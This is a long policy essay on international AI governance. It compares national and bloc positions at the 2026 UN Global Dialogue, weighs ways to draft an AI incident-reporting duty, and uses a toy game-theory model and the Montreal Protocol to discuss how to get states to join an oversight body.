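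None of these surveys can show which agreements a government would sign. Delegates follow instructions from a ministry, which also listens to companies, generals and allies, and which in some countries has little reason to follow public opinion. A national average can also hide a minority with strong reasons to fear a technology that most people in the country like.

### What 327 policy documents have in common

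Official documents are better evidence of what governments want, or at least of what they will put in writing. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, examined 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024. They came from four bodies with mostly non-Western members: 72 from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. The researchers used a language model to sort the material by theme, checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, then mapped the links between themes.

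All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including gender equality, education, work and climate policy. They differed more on methods. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while ASEAN asks companies to build in safeguards. The African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI could widen, and the G20 calls for training data from many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can achieve the same result.

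The shared agenda is encouraging, but the documents can't show that the results are the same. A supervised trial and a promise of better data might have very different effects on someone whose bank uses AI to refuse loans. Some shared themes, such as "digital transformation", are so broad that hardly any government would oppose them. The study's list of 40 themes omits human rights, the subject on which governments are most likely to disagree. Part of the similarity also comes from the same governments writing the documents, since seven ASEAN countries belong to APEC and the African Union is a member of the G20.

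The study did find one clear split, over control of data. APEC and the G20 want data to move across borders. The African Union holds that a state should control data that its networks generate or carry, and ASEAN puts more weight on local control of data and on AI models in local languages. Turobov and colleagues think that no single policy framework could combine these approaches. They explain the split by economic position, since countries with established technology industries gain from the free movement of data, while countries still building an industry want to protect theirs. Indonesia belongs to groups on both sides of the split (APEC and the G20 on one, ASEAN on the other), which is a good reason to doubt a cultural explanation.

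*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares how four legal systems regulate AI. The EU sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The United States relies on separate agencies for medical devices, cars and other products, and the United Kingdom also regulates sector by sector. China issues central directives, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to follow "Core Socialist Values". The American constitution's protection of free speech would not allow such a rule. A federation could therefore hardly give both countries the same law on what chatbots may say, but both could still report a fatal crash by a self-driving car.

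Unclear wording can divide people even within one legal system. Al-Maamari cites an analysis of more than 100 AI systems under the EU's risk categories. The analysis classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%.

### Who mentioned human rights at the UN Dialogue

The statements at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 seem to show a deeper disagreement. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China (G77) and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights, even though the UN programme had a cluster on the subject. International lawyers at EJIL: Talk! compared the statements and found no reference to dignity or freedom in the G77's text either. They concluded that the need for a human rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions".

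But Uruguay was on both sides, since it used human rights language when it spoke for itself and also delivered the G77 statement, which had none. Japan had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which exists largely to protect human rights. A speech lasting a few minutes shows what a government chose to stress that day, and a government can leave out human rights without opposing them.

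The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also calls for much of what a human rights lawyer would want, including transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law. Eight weeks earlier, on 13 May, the G77 had said at a meeting partly about human rights that it wanted AI that "respects human rights". The meeting's subject made the term hard to avoid, but the bloc did not treat the idea as foreign.

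The main difference is in what governments put first. In July the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for money, technology and freedom to set national policy. Four days before the Dialogue, China made a similar argument at the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 65 countries, according to Xinhua's *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026). The statement linked accessible technology to the enjoyment of all human rights, and its first proposal was a "development-oriented approach". None of its four proposals would limit what a government may do with AI. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence on human rights when one meant limits on police cameras and the other meant screen readers for blind people.

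A bloc's statement is also a poor guide to the views of people in its member states, or even of each government. In June 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) endorsed a G77 statement and then listed the rights of women, children and people with disabilities among its own priorities. Global South groups called for development based on rights in a joint statement published by APC.

The co-chairs' summary listed respect for human rights as an area of agreement. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight. Japan and the G77 therefore never had to accept or reject its sentence on human rights.

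### How much misunderstanding can explain

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that mistrust between cultures owes more to misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. They focus on Europe and North America's cooperation with East Asia. They drew on earlier research and a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, but did not measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding.

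China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, but Western commentators often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Chinese observers tended to treat the United States as typical of the West and to overlook its differences with Europe on privacy. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Mistakes about China are harder to correct because few Western researchers read Chinese, while Chinese researchers usually read English.

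Their example of privacy in China is less convincing. They note that in November 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps that failed to meet data privacy standards. This shows that China restricts what companies do with personal data, but Western critics worry at least as much about what the Chinese state does with it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves mention the use of AI to track the Uighur minority and accept that deep disagreements remain over the relationship between individuals and the state.

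Newer evidence supports part of their argument. The G77's statements show how easily a reader could mistake silence for opposition, and the Cambridge documents show more shared concerns than talk of rival camps suggests. But African governments that want control over their data probably understand APEC's position and have different interests. The United States was also responding to a short, clear resolution when it objected to the UN's Scientific Panel.

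People can also mistrust a country they are well informed about. In the Pew Research Center survey, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Some of those who distrusted these two countries may have been misinformed, but others may know a good deal about American or Chinese policy and distrust it for that reason. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend translation, exchanges of researchers and joint projects, which would help the misinformed much more than the well informed. Governments that distrust each other because they are rivals will need some way to check that the other side keeps its promises.

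Their argument is a good reason not to assume a clash of values, but negotiators can't tell from it how much agreement better understanding would bring. Cheap remedies for misunderstanding are worth trying anyway, and organisers still neglect some of them. Three months before the Dialogue, the G77 had to ask whether there would be interpreters. It also wanted the organisers to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are small. An AI federation could publish every draft in all its official languages on the same day, with a glossary that defines words such as "safety". A second translator could translate each version back into the original language before the vote, to catch changes of meaning.

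### One reporting duty, drafted four ways

Participants in the Dialogue wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Drafters can make that change without first resolving everyone's differences in belief.

A duty to report serious AI incidents might cover either of two example incidents. In one, criminals use an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers. In the other, face-recognition software mistakes a man for a thief, and he spends four nights in a cell. The table gives a possible clause for this duty under each of four drafting methods.

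| Method | Possible clause | The hospital | The wrongful arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on practices, but not on reasons | "Members shall report within three days any incident in which AI causes a death, closes a hospital or leads to the arrest of the wrong person." | Reported | Reported |
| Common minimum, with national latitude | "Members shall report within three days any incident in which AI causes a death or closes a hospital. Each member may add other incidents and choose the authority that collects the reports." | Reported | Reported only if the man's country has added such cases |
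| Agree on procedure | "A member shall answer another member's questions about an incident within three days. If they disagree on whether it is serious, five experts decide whether to inform all members." | Depends on a member asking, and perhaps on the experts | Depends on a member asking, and perhaps on the experts |
| Limit the text to a shared security risk | "Members shall report within one day any AI system that escapes human control or could cause deaths on a large scale." | Probably not reported, since criminals controlled the agent | Not reported |

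The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the first method an incompletely theorized agreement. One government might accept the clause because people have a right to liberty, another because wrongful arrests cause unrest, and a third because its police want to know whether the software works. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for a related idea. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, give human rights as an example. Buddhism and Western philosophy can support the same rights even though they differ greatly on the importance of the individual person.

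They also discuss an objection by Wong, who thinks that norms agreed in this way may be too "thin" to have any moral content. They answer that a norm supported by several traditions can be stronger than one with a single justification, as long as each side has real reasons of its own and nobody has forced it to agree. That seems right for familiar cases, but new ones will be harder to settle. Suppose a chatbot persuades a teenager to run away from home. The list of incidents doesn't cover this. Lawyers normally interpret an unclear treaty by looking at its purpose, but these members have left the purpose open. The members would therefore need an easy way to add incidents to the list.

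Giving countries latitude works best for differences between legal systems. The United States could leave car crashes to its road safety agency and medical errors to another agency, while China used a central authority for both. In May the G77 said there was "no one-size-fits-all model" and warned against standards that many countries lack the capacity to apply. But the common minimum has to be specific, because if the clause covered "serious incidents as defined by national law", a government could avoid most reports by choosing a narrow definition. To check whether national systems are equivalent, the federation could send each one a mock report of a hospital failure and see whether it reaches the other members within three days.

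Agreement on procedure is useful when the members can't agree on any list. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) call for "procedural consensus" on coordination and essential standards, and agreement on the main benefits and harms of AI. They worry that powerful states will otherwise impose their own rules on poorer ones. They also fear hermeneutical injustice, in which the people who shape AI and its rules do not accept other people's experience as knowledge.

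A panel of five experts could repeat this injustice. If a chatbot in rural Kenya gave a widow wrong advice about customary inheritance law, she could lose her land, but experts from California and London might see only a minor factual error. The members would therefore have to argue about who sits on the panel and should make sure that somebody on it knows the place where the incident happened. On 8 May, the G77 similarly asked for ethical frameworks that reflect different cultures.

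The last method leaves the most out of the agreement. Bayer, who wants an organisation that deals only with catastrophic risks, argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025) that its first agreement should not refer to human rights or constitutional values. Members would agree on basic safety requirements and a system for signalling dangerous developments, and could add optional protocols on other subjects later. Bayer admits that even this agreement depends on a value, the worth of human life and civilisation.

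Bayer argues that transnational organisations cooperate more successfully when they do not discuss values, and gives the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, as an example. The example is weak evidence because companies can choose whether to follow most IEEE standards, and because the association has published its own ethical principles for AI, *Ethically Aligned Design*. A clause on catastrophes also has the practical drawback that it might produce no reports for years, so officials would get no practice using it and would not learn whether the other members could be trusted to report.

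For incident reporting, a common minimum that leaves the rest to each country looks best, provided that the minimum lists concrete events. An expert panel could decide borderline cases, and a one-day deadline could apply to the most dangerous incidents. Wrongful arrests would be the hardest events to include, because governments whose police make many of them would want to keep them off the list.

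### Human rights and the narrow agreement

Many governments and NGOs would object to leaving the arrested man out. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, wants AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the civil society groups that reported on the UN Global Dialogue wanted companies to check for human rights risks before harm occurs, from development through use.

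They have good reason to worry. A government could use AI to track its critics without breaking a narrow agreement. It would receive other members' incident reports, and perhaps technical help, and could cite its membership as proof that it uses AI responsibly. Ministers also have limited time for AI diplomacy, so an agreement on safety could give them an excuse to drop harder talks on surveillance. Some critics of Western dominance also want rights included. Gwagwa and Mollema, for example, want shared rules that build on existing human rights standards, which UN members agreed on in Vienna in 1993.

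Supporters of a narrow agreement can reply that it need not replace a human rights treaty. States that agree to ban nuclear tests do not give up the ban on torture. A country could join the federation to exchange incident reports and join the Council of Europe convention to protect people's rights. A government that refused the convention might still warn its neighbours about a dangerous AI agent. If the other states insisted on a single treaty covering both, they could lose that warning without getting the man released from his cell.

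This reply depends on the strength of the separate treaty alongside the agreement, and the Council of Europe convention is still waiting for ratifications. General human rights treaties already bind most states, however, and drafters can help protect those obligations. They could specify in the narrow agreement that it does not reduce any member's human rights obligations. They could also keep individuals' names out of incident reports and let members refuse technical help that would improve another government's surveillance. Members willing to report wrongful arrests could sign an optional protocol at the start, without waiting for the rest.

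## Getting states with competing priorities to join

A government may decline to sign a treaty on incident reporting even if it approves of every clause. Joining costs money and somewhat limits its freedom of action, rivals may stay out, and the government may expect to benefit from other countries' caution without joining. The states that matter most to an AI body also want different things from it, and their officials have been fairly open about this.

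### What the United States rejects and what it might accept

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The two governments had different concerns. Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while British officials complained that the text was unclear on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security.

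In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presents that consensus as a sign of broad support. But a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a UN debate that his government rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported.

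In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay sided with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Associated Press reported in The Republic that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

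*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) is the fullest statement of the American position. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios told the delegates in New Delhi, arguing that rules for AI must be local because people's needs are local. Kratsios then offered countries the chance to buy American chips and models, get help with financing from American agencies and a new World Bank fund, and host volunteers from a "Tech Prosperity Corps" who would help them use AI in public services. Any oversight body that hopes to attract developing countries has to compete with this offer, which doesn't require them to report accidents.

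The United States is open to some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which requires taking part in them.

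At home, the administration has even adopted some of the methods that supporters of international oversight want. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 3 December, the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported.

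Regulators in other countries, such as Canada or Singapore, could rely on these audits if the auditors followed a standard that those countries also accepted. No international body would then have to give orders to an American company. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the accord gives foreign regulators no right to see the reports.

### China's case for sovereignty and development

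China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative calls on countries that supply AI to respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposes using AI to interfere in a country's internal affairs. It affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and objects to "exclusive groups" that hold others back. That objection is aimed at American limits on chip exports, but it would apply equally to a group limited to democracies.

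China has kept to these themes. At the UN vote, its delegate asked the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Yicai reported that Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua told a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards and that open-source AI could help close the gap between rich and poor countries.

These positions also suit China's interests. China can expect plenty of support from developing countries in the General Assembly, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so greater openness would help them win users. The positions may still be sincere, since a country that depends on foreign AI has good reason to worry about sovereignty. But China could also invoke sovereignty to refuse an inspection of its data centres, and the same principle would protect any government that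 uses AI against its own citizens.

China and the United States both reject outside control over their developers, and both offer technology to poorer countries. But China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while the United States wants to keep it out.

### The EU's rules and their postponement

The EU already has binding rules, and it wants any international standard to fit them. A weaker common standard would strengthen companies' arguments for loosening the AI Act, and a very different one would force European developers to pass two sets of tests. At the UN, the EU mainly demanded that the Panel remain scientifically independent. It also spoke for 15 other states, including Canada, Australia and South Korea.

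The EU's duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government that the EU urges to adopt similar rules can now reply that the EU isn't applying many of them itself.

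The delay matters less for frontier AI because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. The EU could therefore still bring real enforcement powers to a federation, which few other founding members could do.

### Computing power, skills and a voice

Developing countries have complained for years that others write the rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces the proposal for a scientific panel to the UN's advisory body on AI in September 2024. That body also counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

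When the United States forced the vote on the Panel, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, expressed regret and repeated the bloc's call for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair role in shaping AI governance. Iran also asked that developing countries be heard. But a vote gives a country little influence without people who can read technical standards and computers that can run tests. Countries other than the United States and China share only about a tenth of the world's large-scale computing capacity. Because a regulator that cannot test a model has to trust the company that sells it, the G77's requests for technology and training also matter for safety.

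The table sets out what each group has asked for. The last two columns are inferences from its statements.

| Group | What it wants | What it would probably refuse | What organisers could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Help with specific security threats, and markets for American AI | Orders from an international body to its companies | Incident warnings, and acceptance abroad of audits carried out in the United States |
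| China | Standards set through the UN, open models and respect for sovereignty | Inspections on its territory, or a club that excludes it | A place in drafting the rules from the start |
| EU | Standards that fit the AI Act, and independent science | A common standard weaker than its own law | Acceptance of European tests in other markets |
| G77 | Computing power, skills and a voice | Duties without the money to meet them | A fund, later deadlines and guaranteed seats |

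Several of these offers are compatible. A body could accept American audits, finance a testing laboratory in Nairobi and let China help write the test. The refusals are harder to reconcile, because a body that respected all of them could share warnings and set minimum standards but couldn't inspect a data centre in California or Guizhou.

### Two kinds of barrier

*Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) separates the obstacles to cooperation into two kinds. First-order problems come from competition between states. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, so they care about whether a rival gains more from an agreement than they do. Second-order problems come from international institutions that work badly because they are slow to reform, overlap with one another, and need agreement from a larger number of powerful states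 than in the past. Governments also disagree over which problems to tackle.

The 2026 vote involved both kinds of problem. The American delegate expressed the first-order problem by saying that AI would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". The second-order problem is that winning the vote gave the UN no power over American developers.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that governments should strengthen the existing weak regime complex, by improving coordination between its bodies and giving them more staff and expertise, instead of founding an ambitious new institution. This is more realistic because it doesn't depend on one grand bargain, and improvements in one policy area can support those in another. For example, if the OECD's format for incident reports became the common one, the network of testing institutes could use the reports to choose its next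 tests, and the UN Panel could summarise the results for countries without an institute.

Coordinating existing institutions, like forming a network of regulators, is better suited to sharing evidence than to imposing duties, because coordinating bodies that cannot demand reports does not give them the power to do so. The rivalry that makes it difficult to create a new institution also affects the existing ones. The United States opposes strengthening the UN's work, and China is not a member of the OECD and has founded its own body.

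### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the 21-country appeal are the same text

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal by a group of smaller and middle-sized powers for control of frontier AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. On 22 September the Dutch government published what news reports described as a call from 21 countries. This was the same appeal, since *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same leading signatories and the same three demands.

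The number of countries is less certain. At the launch, Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Two of the 22 were Finnish, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. A count of 21 could come from leaving out von der Leyen and counting Finland twice, or a new country may have joined overnight, since the call was open to others.

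The 20 countries at the launch were:

- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- Asia and the Gulf: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- elsewhere: Australia and Canada

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI models reach certain levels of capability.

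The last function is the most original. For instance, the institution might have to convene its members within days if tests showed that a model could break into banks without human help. States would have agreed on the trigger beforehand, so no government would have to persuade the others to meet. The signatories have not said what the capability levels would be, and testers would have to agree on how to measure them.

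The word "explore" creates no commitment, and the appeal demands mandatory testing from companies, although only legislators can make testing mandatory. Still, the list of signatories is a better start than a similar appeal from the G7 would have been. Kenya and South Africa have also signed the WAICO agreement, which suggests that governments in the Global South don't feel obliged to choose a side.

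The absences are more serious. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China have about a tenth of the world's large-scale computing capacity. The signatories have well under 10%, because that tenth also includes the other non-signatories. The Commission's signature doesn't commit France or any other EU member that stayed out.

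### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom has its own project. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was already talking about brokering a global AI agreement in the week of the Finnish-Norwegian call, which may explain why he didn't sign it. On 30 November he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

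- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

Both the British plan and the Finnish-Norwegian call include incident reports and independent checks. The British guardrails do not mention a new international institution, which may make them easier for Washington to accept. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

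The Compact has no agreed text or signatories yet. It also needs the agreement of the G20, which includes the United States and China and works by consensus. The ministers who met in North Carolina reached a joint statement, but its six headings covered subjects such as innovation, workforce training, intellectual property and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). One heading dealt with AI standards, and none dealt with dangerous models or incident reports. China and the United States could both sign because the text did not require them to settle who should oversee AI.

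Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, calls the British plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among its problems. Unlike a G20 agreement, such a coalition could impose firm duties without American or Chinese consent, but it would not bind the countries that host most of the leading developers. Burnham will probably have to choose between the coalition and a G20 agreement during 2027.

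Britain also plans to reach international agreement before it introduces an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a national law that clashes with the Compact, but Britain would be asking other governments to accept limits that British companies do not yet face in law.

These coalitions may merge. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to work together on AI, including its international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days earlier, at a meeting Stubb joined by video, governments and AI companies pledged in a Paris declaration to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

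### A toy model of ten states

A government that shares the aims of such an agreement might still stay out. A simple model with invented numbers helps explain why.

In a simple model, ten identical states each decide whether to join an AI oversight body. Joining costs a state 4, for example in inspectors' salaries and slower product releases. Each state that joins makes AI a little safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states, whether or not it has joined.

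Suppose *k* other states have joined. A state gets *k* if it stays out and *k* + 1 − 4, or *k* − 3, if it joins. Joining leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do, so no state joins. If all ten joined, though, each would get 10 − 4 = 6 instead of zero. Good intentions aren't enough to keep all ten in, because the tenth state would get 9 by staying out and 6 by joining.

Membership can also bring a benefit that outsiders don't get. If all members accept one another's safety tests, a company in a member state needs only one test to sell in all their markets. If this is worth 0.5 to a state for each of the *k* other members, joining changes its result by 1 + 0.5*k* − 4, or 0.5*k* − 3.

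| Other states already in | Gain from joining, no club benefit | Gain from joining, with club benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | −3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −3 | +1.5 |

A state neither gains nor loses by joining when six others are members. Once seven are in, the next state gains by joining, and the gain grows with each new member, so the last three should join without much persuasion. The difficulty is getting to seven. A club of five would not last, since each member has only four partners and would gain 1 by leaving.

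There are at least three ways to get past this point:

1. *An entry threshold.* The treaty takes effect, and starts to cost anything, only when eight states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early then risks nothing. The eighth ratification takes every member from zero to 8 − 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.
2. *A benefit that does not depend on size.* If members could call on a shared emergency team worth 3.5 to each of them from the first day, even the first state would gain 0.5 by joining. Someone would have to pay for the team.
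3. *A fund.* Suppose joining costs one poorer state 6 instead of 4. Even with the other nine in, it would lose 0.5 by joining. A grant of 1 would turn this into a gain of 0.5. The other nine would each pay about 0.11 and get 1.5 in return, because the new member brings them a safety benefit of 1 and a club benefit of 0.5.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the states are identical. If one state hosted most of the developers and supplied seven of the ten units of safety, the other nine together would supply only three, so each would give up 4 for a safety benefit of 3. The club benefit could still make membership worthwhile, but the members would then have a trade arrangement that did little to reduce the danger.

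The model also assumes that states care only about their own results. If a deal would raise a government's payoff from 5 to 6 but its rival's from 3 to 6, a government that cares more about staying ahead will reject it. This is the first-order problem that Roberts and colleagues describe, and neither a fund nor a threshold removes it.

### How the Montreal Protocol solved the same problem

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a club benefit, a threshold and a fund. It is one of the few treaties that every member of the UN has ratified.

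Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting to them as well. Members also agreed to restrict products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose more customers and suppliers each time another country joined, as in the model.

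Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Eleven small countries therefore couldn't have brought the treaty into force by themselves. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol's fund came later, because the treaty's first version did not satisfy poorer countries. It gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the members agreed to pay developing countries' additional costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if China and India both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so poorer members also help decide how the money is spent.

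An AI body could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries almost unchanged, but the protocol's trade measures would transfer less well. Its members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that a ban wasn't feasible. Trade-backed certification for AI would face the same difficulty with goods designed by an AI model but not containing one, such as a car part.

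If an AI treaty needed members with two-thirds of the world's computing capacity, it could not take effect without the United States. The Kyoto Protocol shows how much power such a threshold gives a large state. It needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States, with about 36%, pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

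A better measure might be the size of members' markets, because members can withhold access to them. On IMF figures for 2025, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together account for about 30% of world output. A threshold of a quarter of world output would let them start the club without the United States or China, while ensuring that it had customers developers would not want to lose.

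Ozone was an easier problem in other ways too. American officials calculated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did so, so the trap described in the model didn't apply to it. Manufacturers such as DuPont could hope to sell the replacements. Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. An untested AI model can't be detected this way, and a government that believes the leading developer will dominate the world economy has a much stronger reason to cheat.

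### A small club or everyone at once

Including every state from the start gives the body legitimacy, because no government can complain that others wrote the rules without it. Governments also have less reason to found a rival body. But the first agreement would probably be as weak as the G20 statement.

A small club could start with firmer duties, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents, but its members would need to include countries beyond their closest friends. A club limited to rich democracies would confirm China's complaint about exclusive groups and give the other 118 countries on the UN's list another reason to join WAICO. It might also be too small to offer much, since the club that collapses in the model includes half the world's states.

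A small club open to any state that meets published conditions seems the better way to introduce binding duties. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call would be good founders, ideally with the United Kingdom, France and Japan. They could begin with services that are useful even with few members, such as a shared emergency team and joint testing, and add market benefits once the club was large enough for companies to care. The founding text should include a fund and some reserved seats, since China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until they were assured of funding.

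The club can fairly reserve a benefit like the single safety test for members, but it should send warnings to every government. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals and the club didn't warn a non-member country whose hospital was next, people could die, and an infected network there might spread the attack back to members.

Such a club still could not restrain a military programme, or a developer willing to give up sales in member states. Those problems require cooperation from the United States and China, which can sometimes agree on something narrow. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Similar promises could supplement the club's rules without either government having to join, though outsiders could not check whether they were kept.

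### Signs that a body is failing

Two organisations can both work on AI without harm if one trains officials and the other tests models, but they cause problems when they set different standards for the same thing. If a Chinese developer had to pass one safety test to sell to WAICO's members and another to sell in Europe, countries would come under pressure to choose a side, and companies would lobby for the easier test. Kenya and South Africa would feel this pressure early because they have shown interest in both camps.

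Forum shopping is harder to spot, since governments always have a respectable reason for preferring one meeting to another. The United States promotes its agenda in the G20, which it chairs in 2026, while China wants standards to go through the UN, where it has more supporters. States also disagree about whether the UN Security Council should have a role in governing AI, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Members can watch for a subject that moves to another body just before a decision. If incident reporting had been on one body's agenda for a year and a large state proposed to discuss it elsewhere, the other members should ask what had changed.

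Some bodies attract members by cutting duties. Organisers like to announce new members, and the easiest way to attract a reluctant government is to delete the clause it dislikes. Each deletion may look reasonable at the time, but a body can end up with 100 members and no duties with a deadline, which makes it another discussion forum. An NGO could track this by keeping the first draft and counting how many duties with a deadline remain in each later version.

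Signatures without ratification, like most of those on the Council of Europe's AI convention, are the easiest sign of weak commitment to measure. Some delay is normal because parliaments are slow, but some governments will sign for the good publicity and never take on the duties that come with ratification. The founders of a new body could ask each government, when it signs, to set a deadline for submitting the treaty to its parliament, and publish the deadlines. NGOs could then check them against parliamentary calendars and question ministers about any that are missed.
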